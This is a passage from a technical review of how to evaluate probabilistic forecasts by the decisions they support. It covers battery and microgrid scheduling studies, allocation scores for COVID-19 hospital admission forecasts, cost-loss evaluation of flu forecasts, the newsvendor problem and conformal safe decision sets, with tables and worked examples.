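4. Calculate how small changes to the model would change that cost, including through the size of the sets, and adjust the model to lower it.

After training, the researchers recalibrated the sets on fresh data. They also calibrated the separately trained models. They tested boxes, ellipses and a flexible shape that uses a neural network and can approximate any convex set, meaning one without dents or holes.

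Over ten runs, end-to-end training lowered the average cost for all three shapes at each of four miss rates from 1% to 20%. It also lowered costs on the worst days. Coverage was close to the target with both kinds of training. When the researchers tested on the last 20% of days instead of a random sample, end-to-end training still lowered costs, but coverage fell below the target because prices had changed.

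The largest cost reduction relative to separately trained boxes was 42%, but this figure includes the effects of both end-to-end training and a more flexible shape. The largest reduction relative to separately trained ellipses was 209%. Cost can fall by more than 100% only because it becomes negative when the battery earns more than its penalties, so the percentage is a poor measure of how much money was saved.

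A simulated investment task in the same paper separates the effect of training from the effect of shape. The table shows the average return at a 10% miss rate (higher is better).

| Shape | Trained separately | Trained end to end |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| Ellipse | 1.29 | 1.48 |
| Flexible | 1.20 | 1.48 |

The flexible shape had the lowest return without end-to-end training and only matched the ellipse with it. The simpler ellipses of Johnstone and Cox, also trained separately, had a return of 1.42, so the lead over the best alternative was about 4%.

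Yeh and colleagues did not include a controller that acts on a point forecast. This omission matters especially for the battery, because an operator who wants the lowest average cost needs only the average price for each hour, as in the battery-trading tests on German prices. End-to-end training may have reduced the average profit that robust decisions give up, without making the battery more profitable than a good point forecast would.

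### Training that emphasizes the largest forecast errors

Cao and Xu (2026), in *CVaR-Guided Decision-Focused Learning and Risk-Triggered Re-Optimization*, used intervals for a problem with binding limits. In two simulated microgrids, the operator makes a robust schedule over 90% intervals for the load, then pays a penalty for any later adjustment. Cao and Xu trained the forecasting model on a combination of average forecast error, average error in the worst 5% of cases, and decision regret. The worst-5% term emphasizes large forecast errors and only indirectly emphasizes the most expensive days.

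The table compares this model with the same model trained without the tail term. The costs are for the smaller microgrid over all test days.

| Measure | Without the tail term | With the tail term |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error, typical day | 281.6 kW | 267.3 kW |
| Root-mean-square error, extreme day | 398.7 kW | 378.7 kW |
| Coverage, typical day | 95% | 100% |
| Coverage, extreme day | 94% | 99% |
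| Average daily cost | $3,805.5 | $3,697.2 |
| Average cost in the worst 10% of cases | $4,035.9 | $3,904.4 |

The average cost fell by 2.8%, and by 2.5% in the larger microgrid. But the central forecast also became more accurate, and the intervals covered far more than their 90% target. The saving could have come from either change. If it came from higher coverage, the operator could get much of it by widening the original intervals, without retraining the model.

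Cao and Xu also tested how often the operator needs to replan. Recalculating the schedule only when it no longer fitted the latest forecast, or had gone too long without an update, raised the average cost by 0.4% compared with recalculating it every 15 minutes, but cut computing time from 59 minutes a day to 5. An evaluator should replan at the same times for every model, because a model can look better than it is if the operator corrects its plans more often.

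### When a point forecast is enough

An operator can often tell in advance whether an uncertainty estimate is worth having. The operator can start by raising and lowering the point forecast by a typical error and calculating the best action each time. If the action stays the same over the whole plausible range, an uncertainty estimate can't improve it. At the charging station, no change in the demand forecast would alter the battery plan.

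If the action does change, the operator can calculate what each plan would cost under each outcome, as in the example with 10 or 20 kilowatt-hours. A forecast near the middle of the range is good enough when overestimates and underestimates cost about the same, when the grid can cover a shortage at a normal price, or when the operator can correct the plan cheaply an hour later. An uncertainty estimate is most valuable when shortages are much more expensive than surpluses, a physical limit stops the operator from buying extra power, and the operator must commit before knowing the outcome. The Milan microgrid, with its 18 kW limit, met all these conditions.

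Prices also affect how much the solar forecast matters. The charging station sold power for as much as it paid, so storing its own solar energy had no special advantage. In the Milan data, the average selling price was half the average purchase price. At those prices, storing surplus solar power saves more than selling it earns, so the best battery plan depends on the solar forecast as well as on prices.

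If forecast errors are about the same size every day, a fixed safety margin works just as well as one from a detailed uncertainty model. A model that estimates uncertainty separately for each day is useful when the errors vary, for example if solar forecasts are reliable on clear days and poor on partly cloudy ones. The operator can then keep a small reserve on clear days and a large one on partly cloudy days.

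### Separating uncertainty from a better average forecast

New forecasting models often change the average forecast and the uncertainty estimate together. An evaluator can separate the two effects by running the same controller with each combination. Here are made-up daily costs:

| | Point forecast only | With an uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Old average forecast | €100 | €94 |
| New average forecast | €97 | €92 |

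The complete new model saves €8 a day compared with the old point forecast, but the new average forecast would save €3 of that without any uncertainty estimate. A fifth run should add a fixed margin, chosen on earlier data, to the new point forecast. If this run costs €93 a day and the complete model costs €92, the detailed uncertainty estimate is worth only €1 a day more than a simple margin.

None of the six studies includes all of these runs, so none shows how much of its saving came from better uncertainty estimates. For each study, the table lists one additional run that would help.

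| Study | Run to add |
|---|---|
| Fernández-Zapico and colleagues | A point-forecast controller that uses the centers of the intervals |
| Saleptsis and colleagues | Accuracy-trained forecasts with a fixed margin |
| Bayer and colleagues | The same controller without simulated forecast errors |
| Atef and colleagues | The same controller with an uncertainty estimate for the load |
| Yeh and colleagues | A point-forecast controller for the same battery |
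| Cao and Xu | The model without the tail term, with its intervals widened to the same coverage |

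## Allocating hospital resources and stock under uncertain demand

In an epidemic, a health agency may have to divide a fixed supply, such as 15,000 courses of a drug, among several places. A forecast that is far too high everywhere can still lead to the best possible division, because the agency mainly needs to know which places need more than others. Scoring the forecast separately for each place penalizes these errors even when they don't affect the division.

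### Dividing a fixed supply

Suppose an agency has K units to divide among several regions. It sends xᵢ units to region i, which turns out to need Yᵢ. The agency wants the lowest value of

expected unmet need = Σ E[max(Yᵢ − xᵢ, 0)],

where the xᵢ add up to K and none is negative.

An extra unit helps a region only if the region would otherwise run short, so a small extra amount lowers expected unmet need in proportion to the chance of running short, P(Yᵢ > xᵢ). Moving supply from one region to another therefore helps whenever the second is more likely to run short. When no such move is left, every region that receives some supply has the same chance of running short. A region that receives nothing may have a lower chance, because it has no supply to move elsewhere.

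In this allocation problem, each extra unit a region receives is worth less than the one before, so the best plan usually spreads the supply across regions. In the 20-item purchase that Zhao and colleagues simulated, by contrast, buying more of an item did not change its value per dollar.

For example, suppose need is uniform from 45 to 55 in region 1 and from 40 to 80 in region 2, with 120 units to divide. If both regions have the same chance s of running short, region 1 gets 55 − 10s and region 2 gets 80 − 40s. These add up to 120 when s = 0.3, so the best split is 52 and 68. When need is uniform from a to b, a region that gets x units has an expected unmet need of (b − x)²/(2(b − a)). This is 0.45 in region 1 and 1.80 in region 2, or 2.25 in total.

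The agency can reach the same answer by first giving regions 1 and 2 their average needs, 50 and 60 units, and then dividing the remaining 10 units in proportion to the spreads, 10 and 40. The regions get 2 and 8 more units. A forecaster who doubles both spreads chooses the same split, but one who doubles only the first gives region 1 too much.

| Forecast | Split | Expected unmet need | Average interval score at 80% |
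|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 and 68 | 2.25 | 22.5 |
| Both spreads doubled | 52 and 68 | 2.25 | 40 |
| Only the first spread doubled | 53.3 and 66.7 | 2.36 | 26 |

The second forecaster's intervals are far too wide and have by far the worst interval score, but the agency loses nothing by using them. The third forecaster's intervals score much better but lead to more unmet need.

Even perfect foresight would leave some need unmet, because the total sometimes exceeds 120. If the two regions' needs are independent, this unavoidable shortfall averages 1.35 units. Average regret is then 0.90 with the correct forecast and 1.01 with the third.

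### Hospital admissions during the Omicron wave

*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2024) applied this rule to real forecasts of daily hospital admissions, which the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected from many research teams. The paper used forecasts made on 15 Mondays from November 22, 2021 to February 28, 2022, each for the day two weeks later, in all 50 states and Washington, DC.

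For each state, a team submitted 23 quantiles: a median and the ends of 11 intervals, with targets from 10% to 98%. Researchers usually grade such forecasts with the weighted interval score, which combines the interval scores for all these intervals with the error of the median:

weighted interval score = [½ × |y − median| + Σ (αₖ/2) × interval scoreₖ] / 11.5,

where αₖ is the miss rate of interval k and lower scores are better. With a single interval, the divisor is 1.5. The canteen's forecast of 100 lunches, with an 80% interval from 85 to 115, would score 3.7 if 95 pupils came and 52 if 160 came.

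Gerding and colleagues compared this score with the regret from a hypothetical allocation. They assumed that every new patient needs one unit of some resource and that the country has 15,000 units a day. For each model, they divided the supply so that its forecasts implied the same chance of shortage in every state. They then computed

allocation score = Σ max(yᵢ − xᵢ, 0) − max(Σ yᵢ − K, 0).

The first term is the resulting unmet need, and the second is the part of it that was unavoidable. When total need exceeds supply, the score equals the number of units that states received but did not need.

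The table shows both scores for January 3, 2022, near the peak of the wave, and their averages over the 13 weeks for which nine models had complete forecasts. The weighted interval scores are averages across states. Most names identify the team and its model. The flat baseline, COVIDhub-baseline, assumes that admissions stay at their latest level.

| Method | Allocation score, January 3 | Weighted interval score, January 3 | Allocation score, 13 weeks | Weighted interval score, 13 weeks |
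|---|---|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 133 | 502 | 81 |
| Split by population | 865 | – | 464 | – |
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 873 | 159 | 389 | 70 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 | 1,473 | 155 |
| JHUAPL-Gecko | 1,034 | 164 | 929 | 110 |
| MUNI-ARIMA | 1,084 | 169 | 707 | 116 |
| COVIDhub-trained_ensemble | 1,089 | 169 | 483 | 87 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 1,175 | 170 | 594 | 93 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 | 643 | 112 |
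| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 129 | 526 | 67 |
| UVA-Ensemble | 2,469 | 213 | – | – |

On January 3, the weighted interval score and the allocation score ranked only 30 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order. JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best weighted interval score but the third-worst allocation score. CU-select had the fourth-best weighted interval score and the best allocation score.

CU-select's forecasts were too low in most states, and the weighted interval score penalizes that in each state. But they were too low by roughly the same proportion across states, so dividing the supply according to them worked well. JHUAPL-Bucky's wider intervals contained the truth more often, but allocating by its forecasts would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. The difference between the two models was 689 units, or 4.6% of the supply.

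Over the 13 weeks, the rankings were much closer, agreeing on the order of 30 of 36 pairs of models. The same four models ranked highest on both scores, though in a different order. JHUAPL-SLPHospEns had the best weighted interval score but only the fourth-best allocation score. Its weekly rank was consistently high on the weighted interval score but varied widely on the allocation score.

The allocation score was highest when national need was close to the supply of 15,000, in the last weeks of December and January. Almost any division uses every unit when supply is far too small, and almost any sensible division meets every need when supply is plentiful. On the first three Mondays of December and the last three of February, the average score across models was below 100. The weighted interval score rose and fell with admissions, peaking just after the wave did.

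Over the 13 weeks, only the hub's main ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, did better than simply splitting the supply by population. The weighted interval score couldn't have revealed this, because it scores forecasts and a population split doesn't involve one. The ensemble's regret was 75 units a day lower, which is 16% of the population split's regret but only 0.5% of the supply. This difference could also be partly due to chance, since there were only 13 weeks of data and the highest scores fell in a few of them.

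### What the allocation score leaves out

A poor forecast can have zero regret. In an example from Gerding and colleagues, two locations have exponentially distributed needs with forecast means of 1 and 4. The best division under this forecast is proportional to the means, so the locations get 1 and 4 when there are 5 units, and 2 and 8 when there are 10. If the needs turn out to be 1 and 10, the regret is 0 with 5 units and 1 with 10. Doubling both forecast means would change neither the divisions nor the regret.

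The allocation score is therefore proper but not strictly proper, like regret in the battery-trading tests. It does not measure whether the forecast total is right, which an agency needs to know if it also has to decide how many units to buy.

Gerding and colleagues also had to reconstruct a full distribution from each set of 23 quantiles. They drew a smooth curve through the submitted values and assumed normal tails beyond them. They prove that the score would be proper if teams had known this procedure in advance, but that it is not proper when the procedure is applied only after teams submit their forecasts. A team whose own forecast had longer tails could get a worse allocation than it would have chosen. Gerding and colleagues suggest that a forecasting hub could announce the rule and ask teams to submit their allocations directly.

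### Does the ranking depend on the assumed supply?

How much a forecasting error matters can depend on the supply. In the two-region example, the forecaster who doubled only the first region's spread causes no extra unmet need with 110 units, because that equals the total average need and leaves no surplus to divide. With 120 units, the error raises expected unmet need from 2.25 to 2.36. With 130, it more than doubles expected unmet need, from 0.25 to 0.56.

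Gerding and colleagues address this problem by averaging the allocation score over many possible supplies, weighted by how plausible each is. For January 3, when actual need was 19,581, they tried supplies from 200 to 60,000 with two sets of weights, one concentrated around 15,000 and the other equal across the whole range.

| Model | Supply of 15,000 | Average, mostly near 15,000 | Average, 200 to 60,000 |
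|---|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 774 | 326 |
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 873 | 1,067 | 438 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 1,216 | 1,097 |
| JHUAPL-Gecko | 1,034 | 1,141 | 418 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 1,175 | 1,317 | 535 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 1,566 | 1,214 |

They describe the rankings as fairly stable across supplies. This is true near a supply of 15,000, where the only change among the ten models is that JHUAPL-Gecko overtakes USC-SI_kJalpha. Over the full range, however, USC-SI_kJalpha falls from third to seventh and JHUAPL-Gecko rises from fourth to second.

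About two-thirds of the supplies in that range exceed the actual need, so a high average there means some states would have run short even when the country had more than enough. Large supplies also make the division depend on the upper tails of the forecasts, possibly including the parts the researchers filled in. An agency that knows its supply within a few thousand units should weight the supply levels it expects, since equal weights mostly reflect surpluses it doesn't expect.

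### How agencies use forecasts

A more basic objection is that real agencies do not divide supplies this way. Officials combine forecasts with local knowledge, politics and expert judgment, and not every hospital patient needs the same equipment. Gerding and colleagues agree that their allocation is hypothetical and propose it as a template that others could adapt, for instance by adding a model of how many patients need ventilators. They also suggest comparing the results with allocations that experts make without the forecast, to measure what the forecast adds to existing practice.

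Their formula counts every unmet unit equally, but an agency may consider a shortage more harmful in a region with many vulnerable people. The rule is easy to adjust for this by multiplying each region's chance of shortage by the harm from one missing unit and making these products equal across regions. If a shortage in region 1 of the example did twice as much harm, the correct forecast would lead to a split of 53.3 and 66.7 instead of 52 and 68. Other concerns, such as whether the public would accept the division as fair, are harder to include.

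The calculation also assumes a single decision that does not affect need. It suits hospital beds, oxygen and ventilators, which treat people who are already ill, but not vaccines, because sending more to a state would lower the number of patients there. During an epidemic, an agency also has to decide whether to keep some of this week's supply for next week.

There is little direct evidence on whether forecasts improve such decisions. *The utility of infectious disease modelling in informing decisions for outbreak response*, a review of 33 studies, found no objective assessments of usefulness, only researchers' reflections on their own work. Mills, Irons and colleagues (2025), in *From metric to action*, propose an evaluation framework for translating infectious disease forecasts into policy decisions.

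Policymakers may find forecasts more useful for answering simpler questions than for setting a detailed allocation. *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* reports that forecasts were easiest to act on when they supported a yes-or-no choice or a comparison of scenarios, and when an expert was there to interpret the forecasts.

### Preparing for a severe flu season

*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues, 2026) considers a yes-or-no choice of this kind. At the start of the flu season, an agency can pay C for extra vaccination campaigns and capacity. If it doesn't and the season is severe, it loses L. As with salting roads, the agency should prepare when the forecast probability of a severe season exceeds the cost ratio C/L.

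Each model's score was its share of attainable value, with the historical frequency of severe seasons as the baseline. The forecasts came from the FluSight Challenge, a US forecasting competition, and covered seven usable seasons between 2010 and 2018. A season counted as severe if flu-like illness peaked at more than 6.6% of outpatient visits.

The CU-BMA model did best. It gave a 0.545 probability of a severe season in the one year that was severe, 0.385 in one mild year, and at most 0.093 in the other five. An agency that followed it with a cost ratio between 0.385 and 0.545 would have made the right decision every year, preparing only for the severe season. Above 0.545, the agency would never have prepared under either the model or the baseline, so the model had no advantage.

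CU-BMA had an average score of 0.47 over cost ratios from 0.05 to 0.95. A model that used only past seasons came second with 0.06, and the rest had negative averages, down to −2.60. The competition's original evaluation used a modified logarithmic score. On that score, these top two models were the worst of those considered here, and Delphi-Density2, which averaged −0.10 over the cost ratios, was the best.

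The reversal depends heavily on one severe season. If CU-BMA had assigned that season a probability of 30%, its value would have been zero or negative at every cost ratio above 0.32. Gerlee and colleagues acknowledge that they had little data and suggest using weekly events instead.

The baseline also makes some forecasts look better than they should. It gave a severe season a 32% chance every year, but only one of the seven seasons was severe. Because 32% is above a cost ratio of 0.2, an agency with that ratio would have used the baseline to prepare every year, at a total cost of 1.4L. Never preparing would have cost L, and perfect decisions would have cost 0.2L. A model with no skill that always gave a severe season zero probability would therefore have scored (1.4 − 1)/(1.4 − 0.2) = 0.33.

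Averaging the score over cost ratios has another weakness, similar to that of averaging daily percentages. Poor results at a few low ratios can outweigh good results at many others, because the score cannot exceed 1 but can fall much further below zero. At a ratio of 0.05, an agency that never prepared would have scored −2.2. An agency that can narrow its own cost ratio to a range should average only over that range.

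Gerlee and colleagues also show why standard scores can fail to distinguish forecasts that are too high from those that are too low. If the true distribution is normal, two normal forecasts with equal spread that are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions have the same expected logarithmic score and the same expected weighted interval score. Their decision costs can still differ. Suppose a severe season has a 30% chance, preparing costs $1 million, and an unprepared agency loses $10 million if the season is severe. If the high forecast leads the agency to prepare and the low one does not, the expected costs are $1 million and $3 million, respectively.

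### Ordering stock before demand is known

A hospital that can buy as much as it wants faces the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. Suppose each unit costs C, and each unit of unmet demand costs L. Buying one more unit costs C for certain and saves L if demand is higher than the current order. The hospital should therefore keep adding units until

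P(demand > order) = C/L,

which makes the best order the 1 − C/L quantile of demand. The canteen's 44th percentile comes from the same reasoning, with disposal costs added. Fixed supplies fit it too. With 120 units in the two-region example, both regions have a 30% chance of running short, so buying another unit is worthwhile if it costs less than 30% of the loss from a missing one.

For a given C and L, only one percentile of the forecast affects the order. Suppose masks cost $1 a box in advance (C) or $5 in an emergency (L), and demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80 boxes. The best order is the 80th percentile, 72 boxes. The table compares three uniform forecasts.

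| Forecast range | Middle 80% of the forecast | Actual coverage | Order | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 80 (correct) | 44 to 76 | 80% | 72 | $76.00 |
| 64 to 74 | 65 to 73 | 20% | 72 | $76.00 |
| 42 to 82 | 46 to 78 | 80% | 74 | $76.25 |

The second forecast has very poor coverage but happens to have the right 80th percentile, so it leads to the best order. The third has perfect coverage, but its order costs slightly more. The second forecast's advantage depends on the current prices. If the emergency price fell to $2, the best order would be the median, 60 boxes, but the second forecast would lead to an order of 69.

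The regret from an order is

regret = C × surplus + (L − C) × shortage.

Dividing this by L gives the quantile score at level 1 − C/L, a standard measure of how good a single quantile is. The weighted interval score is twice the average of the quantile scores at all 23 submitted levels. It therefore roughly measures the average cost to hospitals that each buy their own stock, with the same L and a wide range of purchase prices. An agency dividing a fixed supply faces a different decision, so its ranking of models can differ from the one given by the weighted interval score.

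If the hospital doesn't know the exact emergency price, it can average the quantile score over the levels that plausible prices imply. The result also assumes that the hospital minimizes average cost. In the newsvendor task that Chen and colleagues simulated, the planner made the robust decision instead, so the shape and size of the whole set mattered.

### Reserving capacity with safe decision sets

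Sometimes a hospital has to meet a requirement, such as having enough beds on 90% of days, and wants the cheapest plan that does so. A cautious approach is to build a prediction set for demand and allow only plans that work for every outcome in it. Bao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, point out that this asks for more than necessary, since a plan can still work when the set misses the actual demand. Their method calibrates the set of allowed plans directly:

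1. Define candidate sets of plans from lenient to cautious, each contained in the one before.
2. For each calibration case, find the most lenient set in which every plan would have met the requirement.
3. Take the usual conformal quantile of these caution levels.
4. In a new case, allow any plan from the set at that level.

In at least 1 − α of cases on average, every plan in the final set meets the requirement. The hospital can therefore choose the cheapest plan, even if prices change after calibration.

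For example, suppose bed demand differed from the forecast by −12, −9, −6, −4, −1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 on nine calibration days. For an 80% guarantee, the hospital uses the eighth-smallest score. Ordinary split conformal prediction scores each day by its absolute error, so the eighth-smallest score is 9 and the hospital adds nine beds to the forecast. The new method gives the five days with lower demand than forecast a score of zero, because they can't cause a shortage. The eighth-smallest score is then 5, so the hospital needs only five extra beds for the same guarantee.

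Bao and colleagues tested this on a simulated problem with two resources. The manager has to reserve enough of each resource to meet its demand, and the total reserve has to be at least 1.5 times the total demand. A second version also limits how far the reserve of the second resource may exceed its demand. They trained a forecasting model on 5,000 cases, then calibrated with samples of different sizes and tested on 1,000 cases. They repeated the calibration and testing 100 times.

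With a 90% target, the new method's sets contained only acceptable plans in close to 90% of cases. Sets from standard conformal methods did so substantially more often, one method's almost always, and led to higher costs. These results held whether cost rose in proportion to the reserves or with their squares.

Part of the saving comes from accounting for the direction of errors, as with the sets for the firm's two plans. Opposite errors in the two demands cancel out in the total, but a disc around the forecast still has to contain them. In the version without the upper limit, the first resource costs 1 per unit and the second 1.25, so each extra unit of radius adds about 2.4 to the cost of the cheapest allowed plan, unless the first resource reaches its maximum.

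Bao and colleagues also learned the shape of the sets from decision costs, in a problem where the second resource cost ten times as much as the first. Learning the shape lowered costs for both the standard and the new calibration, and the new one remained less conservative. To keep the exact guarantee, they either recalibrate on separate data or use a more computationally demanding method.

The method's costs can't exceed those of the standard approach when both use the same family of candidate sets, because its final set always contains the standard one. The tests therefore show that the gain is noticeable, but a stricter comparison would include a method that guarantees only the plan the hospital chooses. If prices are fixed, the hospital doesn't need every other plan in the set to be acceptable, so it may be able to reserve less.

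Like coverage, the guarantee counts all failures equally, so a hospital comparing two methods should also measure the average number of patients left without a bed.
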